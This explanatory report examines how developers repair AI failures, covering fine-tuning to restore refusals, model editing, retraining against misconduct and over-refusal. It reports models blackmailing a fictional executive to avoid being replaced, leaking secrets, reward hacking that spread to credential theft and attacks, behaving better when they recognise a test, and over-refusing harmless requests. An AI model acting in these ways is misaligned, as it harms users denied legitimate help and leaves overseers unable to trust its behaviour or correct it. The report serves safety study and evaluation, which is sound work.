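| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

The choice of example mattered. On a Llama 2 model, general refusals brought the rate down to between 0.0% and 0.3%, while refusals about a specific kind of harm left it between 0.6% and 16.4%, with malware the worst. More examples added little safety and made the models noticeably less useful. The team used ten examples for GPT-4.1 because OpenAI's fine-tuning service requires at least ten.

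Zhang and colleagues explain the result using the *gradient*, the direction in which a training example pushes the weights. The gradient from one general refusal overlapped heavily with the average gradient over their full set of refusals, so one example pushed the model in nearly the same direction as hundreds would.

Here, one example was enough to restore a habit of refusing that the models had already learned. An agent that never learned to ask about blank fields may have no such habit to restore. An algorithm also selected the example from 256 candidates, whereas a developer can't choose its first incident.

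The repaired models kept nearly all of their scores on tests such as mathematics, database queries and general knowledge, but these tests don't measure refusals of harmless requests, so they may have missed that side effect. All three models answered fewer harmful requests than they had before the damage, which could mean that they became safer than the originals or just more likely to refuse requests in general.

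### Side effects of editing a fact

*Model editing* changes a specific piece of knowledge in a model's weights. *SCAN* (2026) uses the field's standard measures: reliability on the edited fact, generality across rewordings, locality on unrelated facts, and general ability. These resemble the test for other repairs. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) also measures *portability*, or whether the model can use the new fact in further reasoning. For example, after an edit that changes the clinic's address to another street, the model should also recommend a different bus stop.

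Recent editing methods preserve general ability fairly well, even after many edits. *EngramEdit* (2026) kept over 96% of a model's average score on six tasks after 5,000 edits, though the score on one task fell further. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found no observable loss on six benchmarks. The result can depend on the model. In *FABLE* (2026), all the tested methods lowered a Qwen model's scores somewhat. One lowered them noticeably but largely preserved a Llama model's performance.

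An edit that barely does anything will also leave other abilities intact, so a lack of side effects is not enough to show that an edit works. In the *EngramEdit* experiments, a rival method preserved general ability about as well but was much worse at carrying the new fact over to other wordings.

Benchmarks can also miss changes in behavior. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) compared models' free-form answers before and after an intervention. For knowledge editing, the differences it lists include more looping, contradictions and non sequiturs, and a more detached tone. A multiple-choice test would probably catch few of these. After changing a model's weights, a developer should therefore read a sample of its ordinary conversations as well as check its benchmark scores.

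Editing suits an incident caused by a wrong fact, such as a chatbot's outdated refund rule, although putting the current rule in the prompt would usually be simpler. It is less suited to the clinic's problem, which came from the agent's bad habit. Changing a model's habits, or its broader character and values, takes a different kind of retraining.

### What makes a repair transfer

Across these experiments, the best predictor of whether a repair stops related failures is whether it used varied examples of the same underlying failure alongside harmless cases. The system can learn what the failures have in common from the variants and when the repair shouldn't apply from the harmless cases. The clinic's developer could build the repair from examples of blank and completed fields in appointments, referrals and billing, and save the prescriptions for testing.

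A repair may also fail because it targets the most visible defect instead of the real cause. In one experiment, Tanno and colleagues added random noise to 30% of the training images in certain classes. The noisy images seemed the obvious cause of the classifier's later mistakes, but removing all of them fixed few. Removing the images that their method identified worked better, and many of these were ambiguous pictures from other classes.

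For agents, a patch that checks or changes an action seems to work better than one that adds advice. When Shao and colleagues disabled parts of their patches, performance fell by 3.9 points without the checks just before an action, by 3.3 without the recovery steps after feedback, and by only 0.6 without the extra guidance before a decision. The ranking of these parts differed between environments, so the result is a reason to try an action check first but does not establish a general rule.

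The ability of the model that writes the repair is a weaker predictor. *Rapid Response* reports that, with the fine-tuned guard, switching from the weakest variant-writing model to the strongest cut attack success by about 40%, though the gains didn't rise steadily with model ability. The other defenses barely benefited.

None of these features removes the need for a far-variant test. Staff at the clinic should keep approving prescription refills until the repaired agent passes one.

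## Whether retraining against one misbehavior reduces others

The clinic's developer could also retrain the model on cases where the right response to a blank field was to ask. If the agent learned to ask whenever it is unsure, the retraining would also cover prescriptions, conflicting instructions and situations nobody has thought of. If it learned only to ask about blank fields, the retraining would do the same job as the rule in the booking software but cost more. AI companies have seen both results, and the best documented case began with simulated blackmail.

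### The blackmail experiment

In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies in a fictional office. Each model played an email agent called Alex, instructed to serve American interests. The emails revealed that the company was adopting a more global outlook, that an executive named Kyle was about to replace Alex with a model that shared this outlook, and that Kyle was having an affair. Anthropic ruled out the honest alternatives by implying that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind and that nobody could reach the chief executive in time.

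Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed Kyle in 96 of 100 runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta each in 80, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, no model blackmailed anyone. They had adjusted the scenario until Claude models misbehaved, so the rates don't show how often models would do this in ordinary use, and Anthropic knew of no such case in a real deployment. But Anthropic was in much the same position as a developer after a first incident, with one striking failure and several possible causes.

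Telling Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage or disclose confidential information cut blackmail from 96% to 37%. In a related scenario, where the model could leak military blueprints to a competitor, the same instructions cut leaks only from 96% to 75%.

Blackmail rates also predicted leak rates poorly. In a version of the leak scenario with no threat of replacement, Qwen3-235B leaked in 76% of runs, though it had blackmailed Kyle in only 9% of runs of the blackmail scenario. Claude Sonnet 4 leaked in 17% and blackmailed in 79%. The comparison is rough because the two scenarios differ in more than the type of misconduct, but a developer who measured only blackmail would have ranked these two models in the wrong order for leaks.

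### Three possible causes

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe how Anthropic looked for the cause and retrained its models. They started with three explanations:

- The training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless was accidentally rewarding this behavior.
- Another part of training, such as the part that builds capabilities, had produced it as a side effect.
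- Safety training had a gap, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about badly behaved AI.

They concluded that the gap in safety training was largely responsible. Nearly all of Anthropic's safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. This had been enough for chatbots but did not prepare a model to manage someone's email.

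Several experiments support this conclusion. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI had a name other than Claude, which suggests that some of its good behavior was tied to the Claude character. Training on stories about well-behaved AI reduced misconduct, although the stories were not about blackmail. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account of the work, reports that misconduct fell slightly and then leveled off when the team ran a scaled-down version of Anthropic's safety training on a smaller model. If that training had been rewarding blackmail, misconduct should have risen.

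This is good evidence against the first explanation but weaker evidence against the second, because the reinforcement learning in these experiments targeted harmlessness and could not show what training for coding or other skills might do. The improvement from filling the gap also doesn't prove that the gap caused the misbehavior, since stories about admirable AI might help whatever the cause. The gap is still the most plausible of the three explanations, because it certainly existed and filling it helped.

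### What the retraining achieved

Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 and measured its average rate of misconduct in three *honeypots*, scenarios designed to elicit misbehavior. One was the blackmail scenario, and the others involved sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

The team first tried the obvious fix, training Sonnet 4 on examples of correct behavior in situations very similar to the test. Claude generated tens of thousands of these scenarios, and the team kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model did not take the opportunity to misbehave. Training on them reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%.

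Next the team generated new responses with instructions added to the system prompt, such as to be open about uncertainty and to oppose deception. It removed those instructions before training Sonnet 4 on the scenarios and responses. The actions were as correct as before, but the responses now discussed the model's ethical obligations. Misconduct fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with more data.

The last dataset barely resembled the test. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model only gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how far automated defenses should be allowed to act without human approval. Claude declines to name a threshold, suggests ways to speed up approvals, and recommends that the grid's operations staff and leadership take part in the decision.

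| Training data | Amount | Misconduct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | None | 22% |
| Near-copies of the test with correct actions | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Near-copies with ethical reasons as well | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice format was not enough by itself. In the final step of making this dataset, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its *constitution*, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should think and behave. Without that step, misconduct was 19%.

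The advice data was also closer to the problem than it looks. To produce it, the team gave a model a summary of the behavior that worried them, an AI's willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests, and asked which principles in the constitution applied. The training cases therefore shared a suspected mechanism with the blackmail but differed in almost everything else. The clinic's developer could similarly train the agent on when to ask, using tasks unrelated to appointments.

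In a separate experiment, adding a large set of documents about the constitution, mixed with stories about admirable AI, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. Adding tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to ordinary chat training also helped slightly, even though the model never needed the tools. The improvements from documents and good examples persisted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

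### Why near-copies spoil the test

Training on near-copies lowered the honeypot score but did not improve results on a broader automated audit whose scenarios the team had kept out of training. The model trained on advice did best on the audit's overall measure of misbehavior.

Anthropic's released models showed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on near-copies of the test scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiment is better evidence.

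A model trained on near-copies of the test can do well on them by learning how to behave in an office full of incriminating emails, without learning anything about coercion in other settings. Training on near-copies also makes the test less informative, because a model with only a narrow repair will pass it too.

Suppose a developer thinks a broad repair and a narrow one are equally likely, and that a broadly repaired model passes the test 95% of the time. If the test is unlike the training data, a narrowly repaired model might pass 10% of the time, and a pass would raise the probability of a broad repair from 50% to 90%. If the test is a near-copy of the training data, a narrowly repaired model might pass 90% of the time, so a pass would be more likely but would raise the probability of a broad repair only from 50% to 51%.

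Kutasov and colleagues still consider direct training sensible for narrow faults, such as vulnerability to one particular jailbreak. If the failure class is that small, examples of the known failure cover most of it. They treated blackmail differently because they thought it represented a much broader failure, so they had to judge the failure's scope before choosing training data.

The researchers tested mainly small and medium-sized Claude models and cannot rule out harmful behavior in situations outside their tests. They do not fully understand why documents worked better than chat for teaching the constitution, and they do not claim that any of these methods would prevent reward hacking.

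According to Anthropic, by May 2026 every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had a perfect score on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5's score is weak evidence of a broad fix, because Anthropic had trained that model on near-copies of the test. Its researchers have since found other failures in simulations. After Claude models attacked real systems on the internet, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment that severe. It has since added a test in which a hacking exercise has no permitted solution.

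Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 as much worse behaved in practice than Anthropic's system cards suggest. This is one user's impression rather than a measured rate, but it concerns ordinary work, which honeypots don't cover.

### Attempts with other models

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first taught two open Qwen models the reasons for good behavior, by training them on documents explaining how an AI should think about its own replacement and why good ends do not justify harmful means. They then fine-tuned the models on short conversations that followed these principles, and tested them as email agents.

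| Training | Misconduct, Qwen2.5-32B | Misconduct, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before either step | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written reasoning, no documents | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

The advantage may shrink with enough data. When the team increased the number of conversations to 80,000, Qwen3 did about as well without the documents, as long as the conversations included reasoning.

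A simpler experiment in the same work helps explain why the documents mattered. Li and colleagues first trained two copies of a Llama model on different documents. The first copy's documents justified a preference for certain cheeses by affordability, and the second's justified the same preference by loyalty to America. They then trained both copies identically to prefer those cheeses. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper art and transport, while the second endorsed pro-American political positions. The cheese examples were consistent with both lessons, much as the Replit deletion was consistent with 64 explanations, and the documents determined which lesson each copy learned.

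OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a less encouraging result. OpenAI trained one copy of a model similar to its o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AI systems that chose well in difficult scenarios, and a second copy on documents about AI systems that chose badly. The first copy did better on multiple-choice questions resembling the documents, but the two copies scored about the same on most chat tests. Neither copy's average score on the tests of agents differed significantly from that of a third copy trained without these documents.

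Differences between the experiments could explain these results. OpenAI gave its models no safety training after the documents, while Li and colleagues got their large improvement only by combining documents with examples. The documents also differed in content, since OpenAI used fictional scenarios about particular choices instead of an explanation of the model's own principles. Even so, developers should not expect every collection of positive stories to correct an agent's misbehavior.

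The broadest beneficial transfer came from reinforcement learning. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (*Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, 2026) added a small amount of training in traits such as honesty and openness to correction to OpenAI's usual process. The model beat a comparison model, trained with the same computing power, on 44 of 53 other benchmarks. When the added training used only conversations about health, the model also improved on tests of deception and reward hacking. The benchmark count does not show how large the gains were, and several of the benchmarks measure similar things. Still, memorized behavior is a poor explanation for why training on health conversations improved results on reward hacking tests.

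Using several benchmarks helps even when the aim is to repair a single failure. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents design training methods for ten failures, including sycophancy, deception and jailbreaks, in small open models. The agents improved each method by repeatedly testing it on three to five benchmarks for the same failure. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Tuning on only one benchmark did not produce a method that generalized.

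### When narrow training makes a model worse everywhere

Retraining can also spread bad behavior. In *emergent misalignment*, fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad output makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Researchers discovered it in 2025 by training GPT-4o to write insecure code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect and found it in many other settings.

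Researchers generated 6,000 questions in each of several fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained copies of GPT-4o on either correct or incorrect answers. They then asked each copy 44 unrelated questions. When a user needed money quickly, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. The copies trained on correct answers did not develop this problem. Subtly wrong answers made the problem slightly worse than obviously wrong ones did, so a quick look through the training data may not be enough to prevent it.

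To find out why, Wang and colleagues compared the models' internal activity before and after fine-tuning. One pattern that became more active was associated with text by morally questionable characters, and they called it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, while weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Their explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, and fine-tuning on bad advice makes it more likely to play a character who would give such advice.

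Later work broadly supports this. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced similar patterns in four open models to web pages about villains and domination. The spread is uneven, however. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity before the bad training partly predicted which questions it would answer badly afterwards.

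After retraining on only about 120 examples of secure code, 0.1% of the insecure-code model's answers still counted as misaligned. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced the rate to 0.5%, but left the model more likely to write insecure code than retraining on secure code did. A developer therefore has to test for both the original fault and its spread to other behavior. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehavior had not fully returned to normal even after more training.

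A repair dataset can contain errors. In mixtures of good and bad examples, misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code examples were wrong. The toxic persona became more active when only 5% were wrong, before any misbehavior appeared in tests. Developers who can look inside their models may therefore get an earlier warning than those who can only read the answers.

### What models learn from successful cheating

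Reward hacking is a less artificial example than bad car advice because it happens in real training. In another 2025 study, Anthropic trained models in coding environments where cheating earned a high score, and the models then sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reproduced the basic effect with an open Llama model and 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, so an honest solution would fail.

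They also compared two ways of preventing the spread. In the first, *inoculation prompting*, the developer tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this case. The model still learned to cheat, but on other tests it behaved about as well as models that had never learned to. The second taught the same attitude in advance, with 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model then spoke approvingly of reward hacking and defended it in debates, but after learning to cheat it was more misaligned than a model that had read none of the documents.

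So a model can state a principle fluently without generalizing from it as its developer hoped. The benefit of inoculation prompting is also uncertain. Jose and Stastny note that *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a partial replication by Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute, found no measurable benefit in the models it tested.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested whether a model keeps good principles when training rewards breaking them. They taught OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b a constitution with five rules, then rewarded it for answering harmful requests rewritten as math problems. After 60 steps of this training, it gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for a copy that had never learned the constitution. By 120 steps the two rates were about equal. The model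 with the constitution reasoned that its rules did not apply before 92% of its harmful answers, for instance because a homemade knife was only a small weapon, while the other copy did so before 34% of its harmful answers.

Giving reasons for the rules made little difference here, which seems to contradict Li and colleagues. But the version with the fullest reasons justified avoiding harm on the grounds that America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust. That is an odd basis for a rule against harm, and it might not generalize as an ethical reason would. The training also rewarded violations directly, and no result from Anthropic suggests that explaining a rule, however well, keeps a model following it for long under such training.

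The same experiment shows how a repair can work in chat but not in agents. Before any training that rewarded violations, learning the constitution reduced cheating on short writing tasks but not on impossible programming tasks. Kutasov and colleagues had diagnosed a similar gap between chat and agents in Claude 4. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, also warns that misbehavior arising from reward hacking can survive later safety training.

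In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 real training environments that they knew were exploitable. In simulations of the Hugging Face break-in, the model stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. The version from before this training never carried out an unauthorized attack. But the trained model seemed well behaved in tests with no obvious grader to satisfy, so it would probably have passed an ordinary audit.

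### Models that recognize a test

A lower rate of misconduct after retraining can mean that the model behaves better or that it has become better at noticing tests. Anthropic got an early indication of how much this matters when it added a notice to the blackmail scenario telling Claude Opus 4 to first decide whether the situation was real or an evaluation.

| Opus 4's stated conclusion | Share of 500 runs | Blackmail rate |
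|---|---|---|
| The situation is real | 21.4% | 55.1% |
| It is an evaluation | 64.8% | 6.5% |
| No conclusion | 13.8% | Not reported |

Even if the model had blackmailed Kyle in every run where it stated no conclusion, the overall rate would have been only about 30%, compared with at least 86% without the notice. Raising the possibility of a test seems to have prevented most of the blackmail. Anthropic points out that a model's stated conclusion may not match whatever drives its behavior, so the table does not prove that belief in a test caused the difference.

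Suppose another model has these two blackmail rates and recognizes half of all tests, so its measured rate is about 31%. If retraining makes it recognize 95% of tests and changes nothing else, the measured rate falls to about 9%, but the model behaves as badly as before in real situations.

This is a particular problem for training against *scheming*, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer would not accept. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, trained models against it. OpenAI explains that the tests look for covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately underperforming. According to Khursheed and colleagues, the effect of the training weakened only slightly when the models were trained further for capabilities. That is encouraging, but the effect could also persist in a model that had mainly learned to spot tests for scheming.

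OpenAI raises the same doubt about its own experiment with documents, since reading about AI safety might make a model more alert to being tested. In *Teaching Claude Why*, the models had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so they could not have read about it. But they could still have learned to recognize a honeypot from thousands of near-copies.

Claude's recognition that it is being tested probably explains part of its improvement, but not most of it. When researchers suppressed Sonnet 4.5's sense of being tested, its blackmail rate was 7%, far below Sonnet 4's 79%. However, the suppression may have been incomplete.

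### Explaining narrow and broad transfer

No single explanation fits all of these results.

| What the model may be learning | Evidence for it | Evidence that is hard to fit |
|---|---|---|
| How to act in one kind of situation | Near-copies did not improve the audit | Advice to users improved agents |
| Which character to play | Bad car advice led to suggestions of robbery | The cheating Claude model behaved well when there was no grader |
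| Which principle the examples illustrate | Identical cheese examples taught different values | Documents approving of reward hacking did not stop its spread |
| What a grader wants | The cheating Claude model misbehaved for scores | Health advice reversed damage from insecure code with no grader involved |

The character explanation may explain why 10,000 correct actions had so little effect. Nearly any character might decline to blackmail someone, including one that never noticed the opportunity, so the action alone is weak evidence about which character the model should play. A thoughtful explanation of why blackmail would be wrong fits far fewer characters. Harmful medical advice also fits few characters, and they are bad ones, which would explain why the effects of bad training spread so easily to other behavior. Once a model is playing a villain, even ordinary correct advice is out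 of character, so training on a small amount of it can have a large effect.

This account is speculative. A serious alternative is that models that have had a lot of reinforcement learning learn to please a grader. OpenAI reports that several frontier models, at some points in their training, reasoned explicitly about what a grader wanted. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* suggests that alignment training could teach such a model that graders reward good behavior, without changing its values. The model would then behave well whenever it expected to be graded.

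The two accounts lead to different tests. If character is what matters, the clinic's developer can learn a lot from testing the agent in new situations, such as two doctors giving it conflicting instructions. If the agent is trying to please a grader, those situations also have to look like ordinary work, with realistic records and no sign of grading. The developer doesn't know which account is right, so the held-out cases should be new situations that look like ordinary work. It would make sense for the developer to include the agent's explanations of why it needs to ask in the training data, across many kinds of task, and to check that no example rewards a lucky guess.

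## Detecting and limiting overcorrection

After its retraining, the clinic's agent might start asking the receptionist about every blank field, even irrelevant ones such as the fax number of a patient who has no fax machine. Nobody would get hurt and the staff would lose only a few minutes a day, so the developer might never hear about it. Developers have to look for overcorrection because it slightly inconveniences many people, whereas an incident usually has an identifiable victim.

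### The arithmetic of a broad filter

Suppose users send a billion messages, of which 1,000 are harmful. A filter catches 95% of the harmful messages and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest. It stops 950 harmful messages and about a million harmless ones, or 1,053 harmless messages for each harmful one. Harmful messages are so rare that even a 0.1% error rate produces far more wrong blocks than correct ones.

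If a wrongful block costs a user 50 cents in time and annoyance, the filter is worth having when the average harmful message would do more than about $530 of damage. A filter for help with biological weapons easily meets that threshold, but one for rude limericks doesn't.

A developer can usually make a filter looser or stricter, so it helps to work out what is lost with each step. The settings below are invented.

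| Setting | Harmful messages stopped | Harmless messages blocked | Extra harmless blocks per extra harmful message stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose: catches 80%, wrongly blocks 0.01% | 800 | 100,000 | 125 |
| Medium: catches 95%, wrongly blocks 0.1% | 950 | 1,000,000 | 6,000 |
| Strict: catches 99%, wrongly blocks 1% | 990 | 10,000,000 | 225,000 |

After an incident, a developer may want to go straight from no filter to the strict one. Compared with no filter, the strict filter is worthwhile if a harmful message does more than about $5,000 of damage. But moving from medium to strict is worthwhile only if the damage is above about $112,000 per message, because the strict filter stops just 40 more harmful messages than the medium one.

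The same filter raises far fewer false alarms per real case when the problem is more common. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), about 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, the medium filter would wrongly flag only about ten messages for each one it caught. OpenAI compares detecting these messages to screening for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

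A developer can also make each mistake less harmful. In September 2025 OpenAI began sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model that applies its safety guidelines more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). Someone flagged by mistake still gets an answer, so the developer can reasonably flag more people than if it refused to answer them.

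### Measuring over-refusal

*Over-refusal* means turning down a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks "How to kill a python process", which means stopping a computer program. Developers can measure over-refusal by testing a model on harmless requests that look dangerous, or by counting refusals in ordinary use.

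Two 2024 tests built on look-alike prompts set the pattern for later work. XSTest pairs safe prompts with unsafe ones of similar structure, and OR-Bench collects harmless requests that superficially resemble unsafe instructions. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) used both to audit 21 models with published weights. Some of its OR-Bench results follow.

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered unsafely |
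|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across the 21 models, the correlation between the two rates was −0.03, so frequent refusals are not a sign that a model is safe. With so few models, however, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.46 to 0.41. Comparing models also can't show what happens when a developer makes one model stricter. In tests of cybersecurity requests to its coding tool, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

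Over-refusal can affect some groups more than others. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.32% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people. When a user wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, Llama-3-8B declined to give a response that people might perceive as discriminatory.

Tests on ordinary tasks can miss overcorrection. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), a model with either of two existing jailbreak defenses refused fewer than 1% of ordinary science, math and coding questions, but the same defenses raised its refusal rate on XSTest by 8 and 16 percentage points. Peng and colleagues' test of rapid response could have missed a similar effect for the same reason.

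Look-alike tests have the opposite weakness, because most people rarely send such requests. If 1% of real messages are look-alikes, a rise of 16 percentage points in refusals of those messages would raise the overall refusal rate by only 0.16 points, which is still 1.6 million extra refusals per billion messages. A developer needs look-alike tests to find out which requests the model wrongly refuses, and records of ordinary use to estimate how many people send them.

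Spoken requests may need their own tests. In *AOR-Bench* (2026), which tests models that accept audio, Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% of harmless requests that seemed harmful, and MiMo-V2-Omni refused 45.4%. The rates changed with the system prompt. Unexpectedly, some models refused less in certain categories when the prompt called for scrutiny than when it emphasized helpfulness. It is therefore best to run these tests with the system prompt that the deployed product will use.

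The test should also cover the whole product. In June 2026 Anthropic reported very low over-refusal for Claude Fable 5 on prompts related to its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. But the product also had separate filters that passed flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said these filters triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, according to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*.

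*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that outside testers got very different numbers. Artificial Analysis saw the older model take over on about 8% of the tasks in its index, mostly science questions. Vals AI reported a refusal rate of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions. Some of the flagged requests may have been dangerous, so these figures aren't false positive rates, but they show that how often the filters trigger depends heavily on the user. The filters were a minor nuisance to a typical user, while a biologist could hardly use the new model for work.

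Reviewers can find overcorrection with little effort by reading a sample of blocked messages. With the medium filter, only about one in 1,000 blocked messages would be harmful, so reviewers would soon notice that nearly everything they read was innocent. The 50 harmful messages that got through would be much harder to find among 999 million others.

### Google Photos and the missing gorillas

In 2015, soon after Google launched its Photos app, the software developer Jacky Alciné found that it had labeled pictures of him and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas". Google apologized, blocked the app from labeling anything a gorilla, and promised to fix the problem. The block was still in place in 2018, according to New York Magazine's *Google Removed Gorillas From Search to Fix Racist Algorithm* (2018).

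The restriction was still in place in 2023, when reporters for The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023) tested the app on 44 images. It found cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys. The only primates it could find were lemurs. The restriction had therefore lasted at least eight years and covered far more than the original label. Apple's app had a similar gap, apparently because Apple feared the same mistake.

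The block prevented a repeat of a deeply offensive error, and users lost little by it. Margaret Mitchell, who joined Google after the incident and worked with the Photos team, supported removing the label "at least for a while". She pointed out that people rarely need to label a gorilla, and that with billions of users even a one-in-a-billion error will happen to someone. In 2023, a Google spokesman gave much the same reason for keeping the block.

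It is much less clear that Google fixed the cause. Two former employees told the Times that the training data had too few photos of Black people and that too few employees had tested the feature before launch. Google said it had since diversified its data, but while the labels were off, users could not tell whether this had helped.

The restriction was also too narrow. Blocking a label in one app doesn't fix a system that recognizes dark-skinned people poorly. Years later, a Nest security camera that Google was testing mistook some Black people for animals. Google fixed that problem before customers had access to the product, according to the Times.

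AlgorithmWatch's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* describes another case, in which Google's software labeled a thermometer in a dark-skinned hand as a gun. The label changed to "tool" when the hand had a light overlay. Google responded by showing the "gun" label only when the software was highly certain. This is better than removing the label because it still works in clear cases, but it leaves the underlying bias in place. AlgorithmWatch suspects that Google has not dealt with the root cause, and notes that nobody can identify the exact causes without an independent audit.

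### Gemini's images of people

Google's next well-known failure with images came partly from trying to avoid earlier ones. In February 2024, it suspended Gemini's ability to generate images of people, three weeks after launch. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, explained that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, so that a request for football players wouldn't produce only one ethnicity. The tuning didn't account for requests where a range was clearly wrong, such as those about particular historical settings. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts.

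The suspension prevented further inaccurate and offensive pictures of people, but it also stopped users from making ordinary ones, such as someone walking a dog. Google left the rest of the image generator running, which was more sensible than withdrawing all of it.

Google began restoring images of people about six months later. In August 2024, its *New in Gemini* announced early access for paying subscribers, starting in English. By then, Google had replaced the underlying model, Imagen 2, with Imagen 3, improved its evaluations, and asked testers to try to provoke failures. It kept some narrower limits, including a ban on photorealistic images of identifiable people.

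Google probably fixed much of the problem, since it changed both the model and the tests. But neither announcement includes an error rate, so outsiders can't tell how well the fix worked or which change helped most.

### ChatGPT's mental health restrictions

In 2025 the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, which called his death a tragedy but denied responsibility for it, according to PolitiFact. In October, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health. Seven other parties filed lawsuits in November.

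Sam Altman acknowledged that OpenAI's restrictions had made ChatGPT "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems". Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025) reported him as saying that OpenAI had mitigated the serious problems and could safely relax the restrictions in most cases.

Thirteen days later, OpenAI published some evidence of improvement. In difficult conversations about mental health, the updated model gave an estimated 65% fewer responses that fell short of OpenAI's guidelines than the August version of GPT-5 did, and it improved by a similar amount in conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians who compared the updated model with the older GPT-4o found 39–52% fewer undesirable responses, though they agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. These results showed a partial repair of the model's behavior and were a better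 basis for relaxing restrictions than Altman's word.

Still, the evidence doesn't address the complaint that Altman had acknowledged, because OpenAI gave no figure for how often the safeguards got in the way of people who were not in distress. It estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, so there were more than 600 other users for each person in that group. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported 900 million weekly users, and 0.15% of that would be about 1.35 million people.

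Some critics thought OpenAI was relaxing ChatGPT's restrictions too fast. Sherwood News' *Sam Altman says OpenAI fixed ChatGPT's serious mental health issues* reported that Senator Josh Hawley questioned whether ChatGPT had been restrictive in the first place. Steven Adler, who once led product safety at OpenAI, argues in an essay reprinted by DT Next as *Moral hazard* that the company should prove the risk has fallen before it relaxes anything. He objected that OpenAI's statistics on users in distress included no historical comparison. OpenAI did compare the responses of different models, but that does not show that fewer people came to harm.

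Over-refusal continued after Altman's statement. Five months later, in March 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* acknowledged feedback that the previous model sometimes refused questions it could have answered safely, and could seem preachy on sensitive topics. That caution may have had other causes besides the mental health work.

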